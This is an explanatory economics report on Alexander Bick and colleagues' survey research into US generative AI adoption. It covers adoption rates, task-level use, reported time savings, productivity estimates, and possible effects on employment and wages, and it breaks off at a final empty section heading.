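# What Alexander Bick's Research on AI Adoption Implies for Jobs, Wages and Productivity

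## What the surveys measure and why adoption is called widespread but shallow

The economist Alexander Bick is a senior policy advisor at the St. Louis Fed, one of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks in the US central banking system. With Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University, he measures how many Americans use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts) and how much of their work they do with it. Their ongoing results appear on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, with a disclaimer that the findings are their own and do not necessarily reflect the views of the St. Louis Fed, the Federal Reserve System or its Board of Governors.

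Economists want these measurements because AI's effects on jobs and pay depend on whether people use it, as well as on what it can do. A model may be able to draft an insurance letter, but output and wages change only if someone in the insurance office uses it.

### The survey

The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a national labor market survey that began in 2020 and has included questions about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 answer each wave. They belong to a panel of some 15 million people whom the survey company Qualtrics recruits online, and they earn roughly two dollars per questionnaire. People choose to join, so the panel is not a random sample of the country.

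*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher of Vanderbilt, describes how the researchers try to make up for this. They copy much of the questionnaire, often word for word, from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's household survey of the labor market. Qualtrics fills quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and region. The researchers then weight the respondents so that the sample matches the CPS on 48 statistics, including employment rates and broad occupation. As a check, they compare the RPS with government surveys on things they did not target when drawing the sample, such as earnings, job tenure and working from home, and find a close match.

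The central question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" A matching question covers use outside work. The researchers modeled both on questions about computers that the CPS included between 1984 and 2003.

### How fast use has spread

Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the quarterly rates through FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The last row of the table comes from the tracker.

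| Survey wave | Adults using generative AI for any purpose | Workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

Use for work fell by almost five points in the latest wave, and the tracker includes no explanation. The 45.2% for May in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) comes from the same tracker, so the fall is not a result of comparing two publications. Chance alone is also an unlikely cause, because with some 3,700 employed respondents per wave, the standard error on a change between two waves is a little over one point before adjusting for the weighting. Still,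 work use also dipped in November 2024 and then rose for six waves in a row.

Spending by firms shows no similar decline. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the share of businesses paying for an AI product or service had climbed steadily to more than half by September 2026. Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on method, though. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites Census Bureau data in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs. Until another survey wave arrives, it is safer to say that between 40% and 45% of workers use it than to rely on either recent figure alone.

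In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the spread of generative AI with that of earlier technologies, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. By late 2024, use at work had spread as fast as the personal computer had, and overall use had spread faster than either the PC or the internet. The early users at work were also similar in education and occupation to the early users of PCs. The tracker now gives a stronger comparison, with generative AI reaching about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. The 44% fits the readings from early 2026, not August's 40.5%. The comparison is a little uneven because most workers reach generative AI through computers and connections they already have, while an employer in the 1980s had to buy the machine.

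The trend in AI use is more reliable than the estimates of its level. The June 2025 draft of that paper put overall use in late 2024 at nearly 40% of adults, but FRED's figure for November 2024 is now 46%.

### Colleagues, tasks and hours

A yes-or-no question doesn't show what people do with AI. O*NET, a Labor Department-sponsored database of what each occupation involves, lists roughly 2,000 work activities, which is too many to ask each worker about, so since August 2025 the researchers have narrowed the list by occupation. Respondents type in a job title, and software matches it to a detailed occupation. They then see the ten activities that matter most in that occupation according to O*NET and select the ones they personally do, 4.7 on average. Those who use AI at work also mark the activities for which they regularly use it.

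A task's adoption rate is therefore the number of people who use AI for it divided by the number who do it. AI companies cannot calculate this from their chat logs, which exclude non-users and usually lack the user's occupation. For example, more than 15% of classified ChatGPT messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents," but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most editing is part of a larger task, such as writing a report or a contract.

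Nearly 14,000 workers answered the task questions between August 2025 and May 2026. Bick and colleagues concluded from the answers that adoption is "widespread but shallow." Adoption rates exceed 20% in more than 80% of occupations (weighted by number of workers) and in more than 40% of tasks. But they exceed 50% in under 3% of tasks, and no task has a rate above 70%.

"Shallow" describes AI use by task better than AI use by occupation. In 40% of occupations, at least half the workers use AI, and in about 16% of occupations, more than 70% do. Use is highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87%, while the highest rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The occupation rate can be higher because nearly everyone in such a job uses AI, but for different tasks. Only 5% of animal caretakers use AI, the lowest rate of any occupation,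 and no respondent reported using it for tasks such as driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients.

Individual entries in these rankings can be imprecise because the researchers include any occupation or task with at least 20 observations. With 20 people, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The gap between construction equipment operators (61%) and painters and paperhangers (10%) may reflect small samples as much as differences between the jobs.

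A rough calculation from the published distribution of task rates suggests that workers as a whole use AI for about a fifth of the tasks they report. About 42% of workers used AI across the four survey waves, so users must apply it to roughly half of their listed tasks. Marking a task means only that AI regularly helps with it, perhaps for a few minutes, so a high share of tasks doesn't necessarily mean heavy use.

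Use is much smaller when measured in hours. FRED's figure for the second quarter of 2026 is 6.3% of all work hours, and the tracker's for August is 5.3%. Earlier papers gave ranges, such as "between 1 and 5%," because respondents do not report exact hours. According to the notes to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, users say whether they used AI on one workday last week, more than one, or every workday. They then choose a bracket for the time they spent actively using it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. Someone who works five eight-hour days and picks "every workday" and "one to four hours" could have used AI for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours, or 12.5% to 50% of the week. The range comes from adding up the low ends and the high ends separately across all workers. FRED reports the midpoint, which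 looks more precise than the survey answers it is based on.

The share of hours has grown since late 2024, when it was 4.1%. Most of the growth seems to come from new users, since the working paper shows that average weekly hours among people who use AI for work have been flat. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* attributes the rise partly to existing users using AI more, which the working paper does not support. In a separate question, users estimate how much time AI saved them, and in May 2026 their estimates came to 2.2% of all work hours.

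### Can exposure scores predict who uses AI?

Before economists had data on AI use, they worked with exposure scores, which are predictions of how much AI could affect an occupation or task based on what the technology can do. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model with GPT-4's abilities could at least double a worker's productivity in each task. Edward Felten and colleagues matched the abilities an occupation requires to those that AI systems had demonstrated.

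Bick and colleagues compared six such scores with actual use. Across occupations, the Felten score accounts for 53% of the variation in adoption, the most expansive version of the Eloundou score for 50%, and the most conservative version for under 5%. Across tasks, the best score accounts for 44%. The better scores therefore rank jobs sensibly, but with some large errors, notably for clerical jobs, where people use AI far less than predicted.

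The same two leading scores explain less than 9% of the variation in AI use among individual workers. Part of the drop occurs because everyone in a job has the same score, so if 45% of them use AI, the score can't identify which 45%. Even a worker's exact occupation explains only 18% of the variation, which is about the most any occupational score could explain, and the leading scores explain about half of that.

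The researchers use a simple model to show what else matters. Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the gain is at least as large as the cost:

*g*ₜ ≥ *μ*ₜ + *ξ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *g* is the productivity gain from using AI on the task. The cost has three parts. Everyone doing the task faces *μ*, such as a rule against pasting client records into a chatbot. The second part, *ξ*, depends on the person, for example on their skill or willingness to experiment, and *ε* is the remainder specific to that person and task. Exposure scores are at best estimates of *g*.

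Individual differences between workers account for much of the variation in whether they use AI for a given task. The task alone explains 11% of that variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raises the share only to 13%, while allowing each worker a separate baseline for AI use raises it to 44%.

The researchers suspect that people in similar work differ so much because of learning, since working out how to use AI for one task makes the next easier. Users with at least six months' experience do apply it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users with comparable jobs, but early adopters may just be keener. To get around this, the researchers predicted each worker's use on other tasks from how often different people use AI for those tasks. On that basis, a 10-point rise in use on a worker's other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question. When they compare only workers within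 the same detailed occupation, however, the estimate becomes too imprecise to be useful. Learning is a plausible explanation, but people who are inclined to use AI may also end up in jobs that suit it. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short version of the paper, the researchers expect use to deepen as more workers gain experience, a forecast that depends on the learning explanation being right.

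### What the figures may miss

All of this depends on what people report about themselves and on who answers. People who take paid online surveys may be more comfortable with software than others of the same age, education and occupation, and weighting cannot correct for that. There is a hint of this bias in the researchers' own checks, where computing, mathematics and statistics is the most overrepresented college major among the RPS's graduates relative to Census Bureau data.

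Outside surveys partly support the RPS estimates. The researchers found that ChatGPT use in the RPS was close to a 2024 estimate from a Pew survey that recruited people through randomly chosen addresses. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used AI chatbots, according to Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. The RPS figure for that month was 58%, but it leaves out people over 64 and covers image and video tools as well as chatbots. The two results are compatible, but they differ too much in scope to rule out a few points of bias.

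The surveys can also undercount AI use, because people do not notice some of it, such as writing suggestions built into an email program. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable given unnoticed use, but the rates could still be too high if AI users are more likely than others to join the panel.

AI agents, which carry out long jobs with little supervision, raise a newer problem. The survey's definition is built around prompts, and its examples are ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. A worker whose company runs an agent on incoming invoices may never write a prompt and may truthfully answer that they don't use AI. Workers who say they do use it report only the time they spend actively using it. If an agent writes code for three hours while its user sits in meetings, the user might report ten minutes.

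## From hours saved to productivity, and how long it may take

AI raises labor productivity (output per hour worked) if the people who use it get more done in the time they work. Bick, Blandin and Deming try to measure this by asking workers who used generative AI for their job last week how many additional hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without it. The possible answers run from "less than 1 hour" to "more than 4 hours," and people who didn't use AI are counted as having saved no time.

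### More users, but similar savings per user

In November 2024, workers who used generative AI reported that it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2025). Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives quarterly figures for all workers, including those who don't use AI. On that measure, savings rose from 1.41% of work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026.

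Most of that rise seems to come from more people using AI, not from larger savings per user. According to FRED Blog, 39.2% of workers used AI for their job in the past week in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing 2.17% by that share gives savings of about 5.5% of users' hours, hardly more than in November 2024. This is approximate because it assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks. Savings per hour of AI use also changed little, at about a third of an hour in both late 2024 and spring 2026.

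The flat average is surprising because the models improved so much in those eighteen months. Newer users may save less time than experienced ones and pull the average down. The answer brackets also hide large savings. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of the US and Europe by Bick, Blandin, Deming, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Jonas Jessen, counts "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five. This is conservative, as the paper says, but it means a programmer whose AI agent saves 15 hours a week counts the same as one who saves five. The question will therefore miss much of the gain if agents take over long stretches of work.

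### From saved hours to output

To estimate how much the time savings could raise productivity, the economists put their data on hours, wages and time savings into a standard model of the whole economy's production. In the February 2025 post, savings of 1.4% of hours implied a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. The gain is probably smaller than the time saved because production also takes capital, such as buildings and machines, which saving workers' time doesn't increase. That November, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) repeated the exercise in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* with savings of 1.6% and got a gain of up to 1.3%. At the same ratio, the latest time savings of 2.17% would give a gain of roughly 1.7%. These are total gains since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, not gains per year.

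These gains are also only potential. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on other work, or may relax. Economists call this on-the-job leisure, and it makes the worker better off without adding to output. It is easiest when the employer doesn't know about the AI, which was probably common at first. The February post cites an estimate that only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by early 2024. Bick expects this leisure to decline as firms learn that their workers use AI. "They are just going to expect more output," he said in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025).

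The survey can also miss gains. If a firm automates a task completely and lets the staff go, nobody is left to report the time saved. And some workers use AI to do a better job in the same number of hours, which the question doesn't capture.

In their 2026 working paper on tasks, Bick and colleagues give a formula that breaks the gain into parts:

productivity gain = Σₜ *ω*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *g*ₜ

For each task *t*, *ω* is its share of all work in the economy, *a* is its adoption rate, and *g* is the productivity gain for people who use AI on it. The formula multiplies the three and adds the results across all tasks.

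Suppose an economy has only two tasks, writing and everything else. Writing makes up 20% of all work, and 40% of writers use AI, which makes them 15% more productive. In the other 80% of work, 10% of workers use AI, and it makes them 5% more productive. Writing adds 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.15, or 1.2%, to overall productivity, and the rest adds 0.4%, for a total gain of 1.6%. Doubling adoption among writers would raise the total to 2.8%, while doubling it in everything else would raise the total only to 2%, even though everything else is four times as much work.

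The survey provides the shares and the adoption rates, but it measures how many people do a task, not how long they spend on it. The gains per user have to come from workers' own estimates or from experiments. Workers use AI for about a fifth of their tasks and save about 2.2% of their hours, which roughly implies an average gain of 11% on tasks where AI helps, well below what most experiments find. The difference would make sense if AI speeds up only part of each task, such as the first draft of a contract but not the negotiation.

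### Can workers judge what they save?

To estimate the hours AI saved them, respondents have to imagine the same week without it, which nobody observes. They may overstate the savings because they forget the time they spent rewording prompts or fixing mistakes, or because they like the tool. Bick and his coauthors respond that their figures match those from experiments, many of which gave AI to a random group of workers and compared them with the rest.

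*Mind the Gap* reviews eight such studies. The gains average 31% and range from 5% for taxi drivers with AI route suggestions to 96% for radiologists. Customer support agents gained 15%, and programmers gained 55% on a coding task. In the paper's own surveys in seven countries, users save 5.8% of their total hours, or 0.6 hours for each hour of AI use. Bick and colleagues consider both numbers "broadly in line" with the experiments.

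That is a weak test, because a range of 5% to 96% would fit almost anything. Savings per hour of use are a fairer comparison, since the experiments mostly measure work done with AI. By that measure, the seven-country figure is about twice the experimental average, while the quarterly US survey's figure, a third of an hour, is very close to it. The authors also point out that researchers may pick settings where AI looks promising and that studies finding no effect may go unpublished. If so, the experimental average and the US figure that matches it could both be too high.

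Hours saved can also overstate productivity gains, because workers can truthfully report saving time even when their work gets worse. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did worse work with AI on tasks that the experimenters had chosen to be beyond its abilities. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business adviser, revenue rose 15% for the strong performers and fell 10% for the weak ones.

Evidence from employers is mixed. About 80% of firms in a survey of executives reported no effect of AI on productivity, according to TBPN's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026), and the executives expected a gain of just 1.4% over the next three years. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, by contrast, businesses in the bank's district said AI helps them produce more with their existing staff. Executives who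 reported no effect could have missed a gain of 1% or 2%, because many other things also affect their sales.

In a study that Faster, Please! quotes, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had virtually no effect on Danish workers' pay or working hours in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, despite wide use. The workers therefore didn't turn the time they saved into shorter weeks. They either produced more without earning more or worked a little less hard, and data on pay and hours can't show which.

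Workers' estimates are decent evidence that many people save some time with AI, but much weaker evidence of how much more the economy produces.

### Industries that use more AI have grown faster

If saved time does become output, productivity should grow faster in industries that use more AI. *Mind the Gap* tests this on about 270 country-industry pairs in 29 European countries. The researchers relate growth in output per worker to the share of firms using AI in 2025, after controlling for the average growth of each country and industry. This shows whether, say, productivity in Swedish retailing grew faster than one would expect from Sweden's overall growth and retailing's growth elsewhere. As a check, they run the same regression for 2015 to 2019, when growth shouldn't be related to AI use in 2025.

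The US is a single country, so they can't use the same controls there. Instead, they compare each industry's recent growth with its 2015–2019 trend and relate the difference to the share of its workers who use AI.

| Region and period | Extra cumulative growth with 10 points more AI adoption | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2015–2019 (check) | 0.4 to 1.0 points | None |
| Europe, 2019–2024 | 2.4 to 5.0 points | At the 5% level in one of four versions |
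| Europe, 2022–2024 | 2.2 to 5.2 points | At the 5% level in all four versions |
| US, 2019–2025 | 3.7 points | Correlation of 0.49 |
| US, 2022–2025 | 2.9 points | Correlation of 0.46 |

On Brookings' economics podcast, Bick summed this up as 2 to 5 points of extra productivity growth since 2022 for every 10 points of adoption. He also stressed that these are correlations, since nobody can assign AI to whole industries at random. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a short version of the paper, adds that the heaviest adopters may already have been on an upswing for other reasons. The 2015–2019 check can't rule out an upswing that began later. The European adoption figures also date from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, so thriving industries may simply have had more money to spend on AI.

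The estimates also look too big for saved time to explain. In the paper's surveys, 43% of US workers use AI and the time saved is 2.3% of all work hours, so 10 points more adoption should go with about half a point more time saved. In the US regression, it goes with 2.9 points of productivity, more than five times as much. The November 2025 post has a similar problem. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the post found that industries with one point more time savings had 2.7 points more growth relative to trend. Perhaps AI raises output in ways workers don't think of as saving time. It seems at least as likely that adoption goes along with other things that raise productivity. Good management is an obvious candidate, because the paper also finds that firms with performance-based pay and promotion encourage AI use more.

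Bick told Brookings that the results don't extrapolate cleanly to the whole economy, where a war or a tax reform can affect productivity at the same time. If they did, a gain of 2.9 points per 10 points of adoption would mean that productivity in a workforce with 43% adoption had risen by over 12 points since late 2022. US labor productivity grew by only about 5.5% in total between then and mid-2025.

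The authors do extrapolate to a limited extent, applying the estimate to the 11-point adoption gap between the US and Europe. That gives the US 3.2 points of extra growth since 2022. Their time-savings data suggest an advantage of 0.9 points, which is the safer number because it doesn't attribute to AI the effects of other differences between high-adoption industries and the rest.

### What the national figures can show

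US productivity growth has picked up, from 1.43% a year between 2015 and 2019 to 2.16% a year between the end of 2022 and mid-2025. Bick and colleagues calculated in November 2025 that this put productivity about 1.9% above its pre-Covid trend. A gain of 1.3% from AI would account for two-thirds of that. But the result depends heavily on the trend chosen. If normal growth were 1.7% a year, productivity would be only about 1.2% above trend, which is less than the supposed gain from AI.

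The pickup also has other explanations. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low, which raises the average for the workers who remain. A sharp fall in temporary jobs has had a similar effect, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Economists at the Kansas City Fed found that a small set of industries produced most of the gains, and that AI adoption explained little about which industries these were. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) compared sectors and found a positive link between AI adoption and the pickup, but described the results as mixed.

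The AI boom can raise labor productivity without making anyone better at their job. New data centers increase capital per worker, as the St. Louis Fed (2026) explains, and this usually raises output per hour. Economists therefore also look at total factor productivity (TFP), which measures output relative to labor and capital together. Time savings should raise TFP, because workers who save time produce more with the same equipment.

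Total factor productivity (TFP) has not grown faster than usual since ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, it has grown 1.11% a year, below its historical average of 1.23%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* reports growth of just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though one year of TFP data is noisy. Still, if AI has added more than 1% to output, something else must have held TFP back by about as much, and Bick and his coauthors don't identify what.

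### Where further gains could come from

Each term in the task formula can change over time, and Bick and colleagues use this to describe four ways in which the gain could grow:

- Workers learn to use AI and apply it to more of their tasks, which raises adoption. Employers can speed this up with coaching or encouragement.
- Barriers to particular tasks come down. A hospital might get an AI system that complies with medical privacy law, for example.
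- AI gets better. This helps people who already use it and makes it worth the trouble for some who don't.
- Work shifts between tasks. A task should take up more of people's time if AI makes their work on it more valuable, and less if AI replaces them. The authors leave this channel to future research.

They have the most evidence on learning. They compared newer with more experienced users, looked for spillovers from one task to another, and tested whether AI use at work carries over to home.

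To do so, they predicted whether each of 11,609 workers used AI on the job, based on how often other people used it for the same tasks. They then checked whether workers whose tasks made them likely users also used AI more in their free time. By this estimate, using AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

This fits the learning explanation, though here too people who like AI may have ended up in jobs that suit it. The researchers' cross-task estimates barely differ from simple correlations, which they see as some evidence that such sorting is modest.

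People who already use AI may not save much more time through learning alone, though. On average, they use it for a little over two of their listed tasks, and experienced users use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. If every user added 0.4 tasks and savings grew in proportion, total savings would rise from 2.2% of hours to about 2.6%. Larger gains would have to come from people who don't use AI yet, or from much bigger savings per task.

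### The wait for reorganization

Blandin thinks the big gains from new technologies usually come when firms change how they organize work. On the Brookings podcast he gave the example of electricity, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. Electric motors were widely available in the 1880s, but the productivity gains mostly didn't appear until the 1920s. Factories were laid out around a steam engine in the basement, which turned a central shaft that drove every machine through belts and pulleys. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which achieved little. The breakthrough came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and led to the assembly line.

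Steam had also been slow. The IMF (2025) cites research by Nicholas Crafts showing that its gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first such a small part of the economy. Generative AI doesn't have that problem, since it reached more than 40% of American workers within four years. A law firm can also reorganize around AI without replacing its building.

It does have to decide who checks the AI's work, what junior staff should do instead, and how to bill clients for a job that used to take a day and now takes an hour. Blandin suspects that much of today's gain comes from people using AI within their existing routines, like the factory owners with their one large motor. Some firms are at least spending more. Fortune (2026) reports St. Louis Fed research in which companies that spoke favorably about AI on earnings calls had also raised their investment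 and research budgets. The researchers hadn't found that link in 2024.

The forty-year wait for electricity is therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take. If firms do reorganize, the time-savings question may not capture the change, because it asks how long the same work would have taken without AI, and people may no longer be doing the same work.

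## What adoption implies for employment, wages and inequality

If AI lets an industry produce more per worker, its employers can either sell more or employ fewer people. The St. Louis Fed wrote in an October 2025 article about Bick's work that a firm may cut staff if its productivity keeps rising but demand for its products barely grows.

### No clear link between AI use and industry employment

*Mind the Gap* looks for effects on employment with the same comparisons it uses for productivity. Bick and colleagues replace productivity growth with employment growth for Europe, and with growth in each industry's share of national employment for the US.

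| Region and period | Employment growth with 10 points more AI adoption | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2015–2019 (check) | 1.1 to 2.5 points higher | At the 5% level in one of four versions |
| Europe, 2019–2025 | 1.7 to 2.6 points lower | None |
| Europe, 2022–2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points lower | None |
| US, 2019–2025 and 2022–2025 | Essentially no relationship | None |

Bick and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of either job gains or job losses. In their short version for the St. Louis Fed, they add that the early data offer little support for the most alarming scenarios, though this may change as the technology matures.

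However, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Judging by the published p-values, the margin of error on the main European estimate for 2022–2025 runs from about 3.4 points less employment growth to 2.2 points more. The 2015–2019 check is also less reassuring for employment than for productivity. In the main version, the industries that now use AI most were adding jobs faster than expected before the pandemic, and they have added them a little more slowly since. The slowdown could be an early effect of AI or the end of a hiring boom. The US comparison, which does subtract the earlier trend, shows no such slowdown.

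Industry totals can also hide losses for particular groups. Bick made this point on the Brookings podcast, using the example of people starting out in highly exposed occupations, who may find it harder to get hired than they would have a few years ago. Suppose people in their early twenties make up 8% of an industry's staff and one in six of them loses their job. Total employment falls by only 1.3%, which is well within the margin of error, and even that drop would disappear if the industry hired a few additional experienced workers.

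### Unemployment has risen more in occupations that use AI

In *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*, Ozkan and Sullivan (2025), two other researchers at the St. Louis Fed, got a more worrying result. They compared the change in each occupation's unemployment rate between 2022 and 2025 with its exposure score and its adoption rate in the RPS. The correlation with adoption was 0.57, according to Pringle (2025) in *The professions trying to get ahead with AI are those most likely…*.

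Reason's *No, These New Studies Don't Show an AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Coming* (2025) reports the change in unemployment at the two extremes. In computer and mathematical jobs, where 45% of workers used AI, unemployment rose by 1.2 percentage points. In personal services, where fewer than 10% did, it rose by less than 0.1 points.

Ozkan and Sullivan wrote that "we may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement," CFO Dive reported, but they called their findings preliminary. Their analysis uses Bick's survey, though he did not co-write it.

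The starting year is a problem because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back in 2022 and 2023, so unemployment among programmers would probably have risen even without AI. Ozkan acknowledged in the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI* (2026) that the change may partly be a return to historical averages. He still thought the pattern pointed to a fundamental shift in the labor market, because the rise in unemployment was concentrated among recent graduates and workers in exposed occupations.

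This analysis doesn't necessarily conflict with *Mind the Gap*. Programmers work in banks, hospitals and shops as well as in software companies, so a weak job market for programmers may not cause a decline in any one industry. An occupation can also add jobs while its unemployment rate rises, if the number of people looking for that kind of work grows faster. But the correlation of 0.57 is weak evidence that AI caused the rise in unemployment, because it is based on so few broad occupation groups and one very unusual starting year.

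### Young workers: fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but no jump in unemployment

The best evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, after controlling for whatever else was happening at each firm. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady.

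The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work instead of assisting with it. It remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, so the end of the tech boom is a less convincing explanation. An August 2026 update again found that entry-level jobs were hit hardest, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

Other researchers find smaller effects, or none. The Dallas Fed calculated that the share of employed 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labor force, so the drop amounts to less than 0.1% of all workers. Layoffs didn't seem to be the cause. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some evidence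 that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

The newest study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), covers the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that AI use at work might now be widespread enough to have visible effects, and that graduates looking for their first job would feel them most. They found no spike in graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but don't qualify as unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the comparisons still show no significant increase.

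These findings would be consistent if employers have stopped filling some junior positions and young people have found other work. When a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop instead of one in software, software employment is lower but unemployment does not rise, even though the graduate is worse off.

Both the payroll study and Anthropic's use chat logs to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. Bick and colleagues argue that such measures are probably inaccurate because the software that classifies chats usually has no information on the user's occupation, and they propose using their own adoption rates instead. Repeating the payroll analysis with those rates would be a good test of whether young people are faring worse in the occupations where workers actually use AI.

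### How AI can raise one worker's pay and lower a colleague's

The main source on wages is a model that Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*. They label the results "very preliminary."

In the model, each worker divides a fixed amount of time between generic labor, which generative AI can do, and nuanced labor, which it can't. For a lawyer, drafting a standard contract might be generic, and working out what the other side will accept might be nuanced. Some lawyers are better at one and some at the other.

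Workers can do the generic part of their job themselves or have AI do it under their direction. AI is equally productive for everyone in an occupation, so workers adopt it only if it does this work faster than they do. Other things equal, people who are slow at generic work therefore gain most from AI.

In the version that the economists ran, a worker's output is

*y* = *A* × *G*^*α* × *N*^(1−*α*)

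*G* is what the worker gets done in generic labor, *N* is what they get done in nuanced labor, and *A* is a constant. The generic share, *α*, determines how much the generic part matters. Under this formula, workers spend a share *α* of their time on the generic part, with or without AI.

That lets the economists estimate *α* from the survey, because it equals the share of hours that users spend on AI. Across broad occupation groups, that share ranges only from about 9% to 18%, while the adoption rate ranges from 19% to 63%. They use the differences in adoption to estimate how productive AI is in each occupation.

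If an occupation has a generic share of 0.15 and AI makes a worker 1.4 times as productive at the generic part, adopting AI multiplies the worker's output by 1.4^0.15, an increase of about 5%. The gain is small because AI doesn't speed up the other 85% of the job.

Workers' pay depends on how much they produce and what their output is worth. If lawyers produce more contracts, each contract sells for less. Under the paper's assumptions, an occupation's pay per unit of output falls by about 0.7% for every 1% that its output grows relative to the whole economy's. If pay per unit falls by 2%, a worker who produces 5% more by using AI earns about 3% more, while a colleague who doesn't use AI produces as much as before and earns 2% less.

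Total pay in the occupation still rises because the pay rate falls by less than output grows. Workers in other occupations also benefit because their work has become relatively scarce.

### Small average effects, with losers in the occupations that use AI most

The economists set the model to match adoption, time savings and wages in 2025 and compared the result with a world without generative AI. With generative AI, labor productivity was 2.0% higher, or 1.2% after an adjustment for labor's share of income. The variance of log wages, a common measure of inequality, was 0.9% higher. This is a small change, widening the typical spread of wages by less than half a percent. About half of the increase came from larger gaps between occupations and half from larger gaps within them.

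In most occupations, everyone's pay rises. The exceptions are the six with the highest adoption: computing and mathematics, management, law, media and entertainment, science, and education. The pay rate falls in those six, where about half the workers lose roughly 1% of their wages and the other half gain roughly 5%.

Inequality rises within occupations even though AI helps people with weak generic skills most, probably because of how the economists link generic skill to nuanced skill. They choose the link so that the model matches the wage gap between AI users and non-users. If users earn more, then in the model they must be weak at generic work but strong at nuanced work, like a senior lawyer who drafts slowly. AI then helps people who already earn more. The survey doesn't measure either skill, so this part of the result depends on the model being right about why people use AI.

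The model also leaves out two of the main ways in which AI could hurt workers or help them adjust. It assumes that someone always has to operate the AI, so AI can't fully automate a job. It also assumes that workers can't change occupation, although leaving one where pay is falling would limit their losses and raise pay for those who stay. The authors say they are working on adding both. No later version appears to be public, and their 2026 tasks paper uses a simpler framework without wages.

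Nobody in the model can become unemployed, so AI affects workers only through their pay. In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed much more than pay. The model is therefore more useful for showing how AI could make pay more unequal among people who keep their jobs than for estimating how much workers as a whole could lose.

In the model, AI is also free and employers keep none of the gain. The paper lists paid subscriptions and employers with the power to hold down wages as cases to consider. Either would leave workers with less of the gain.

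### What computers did for pay and jobs

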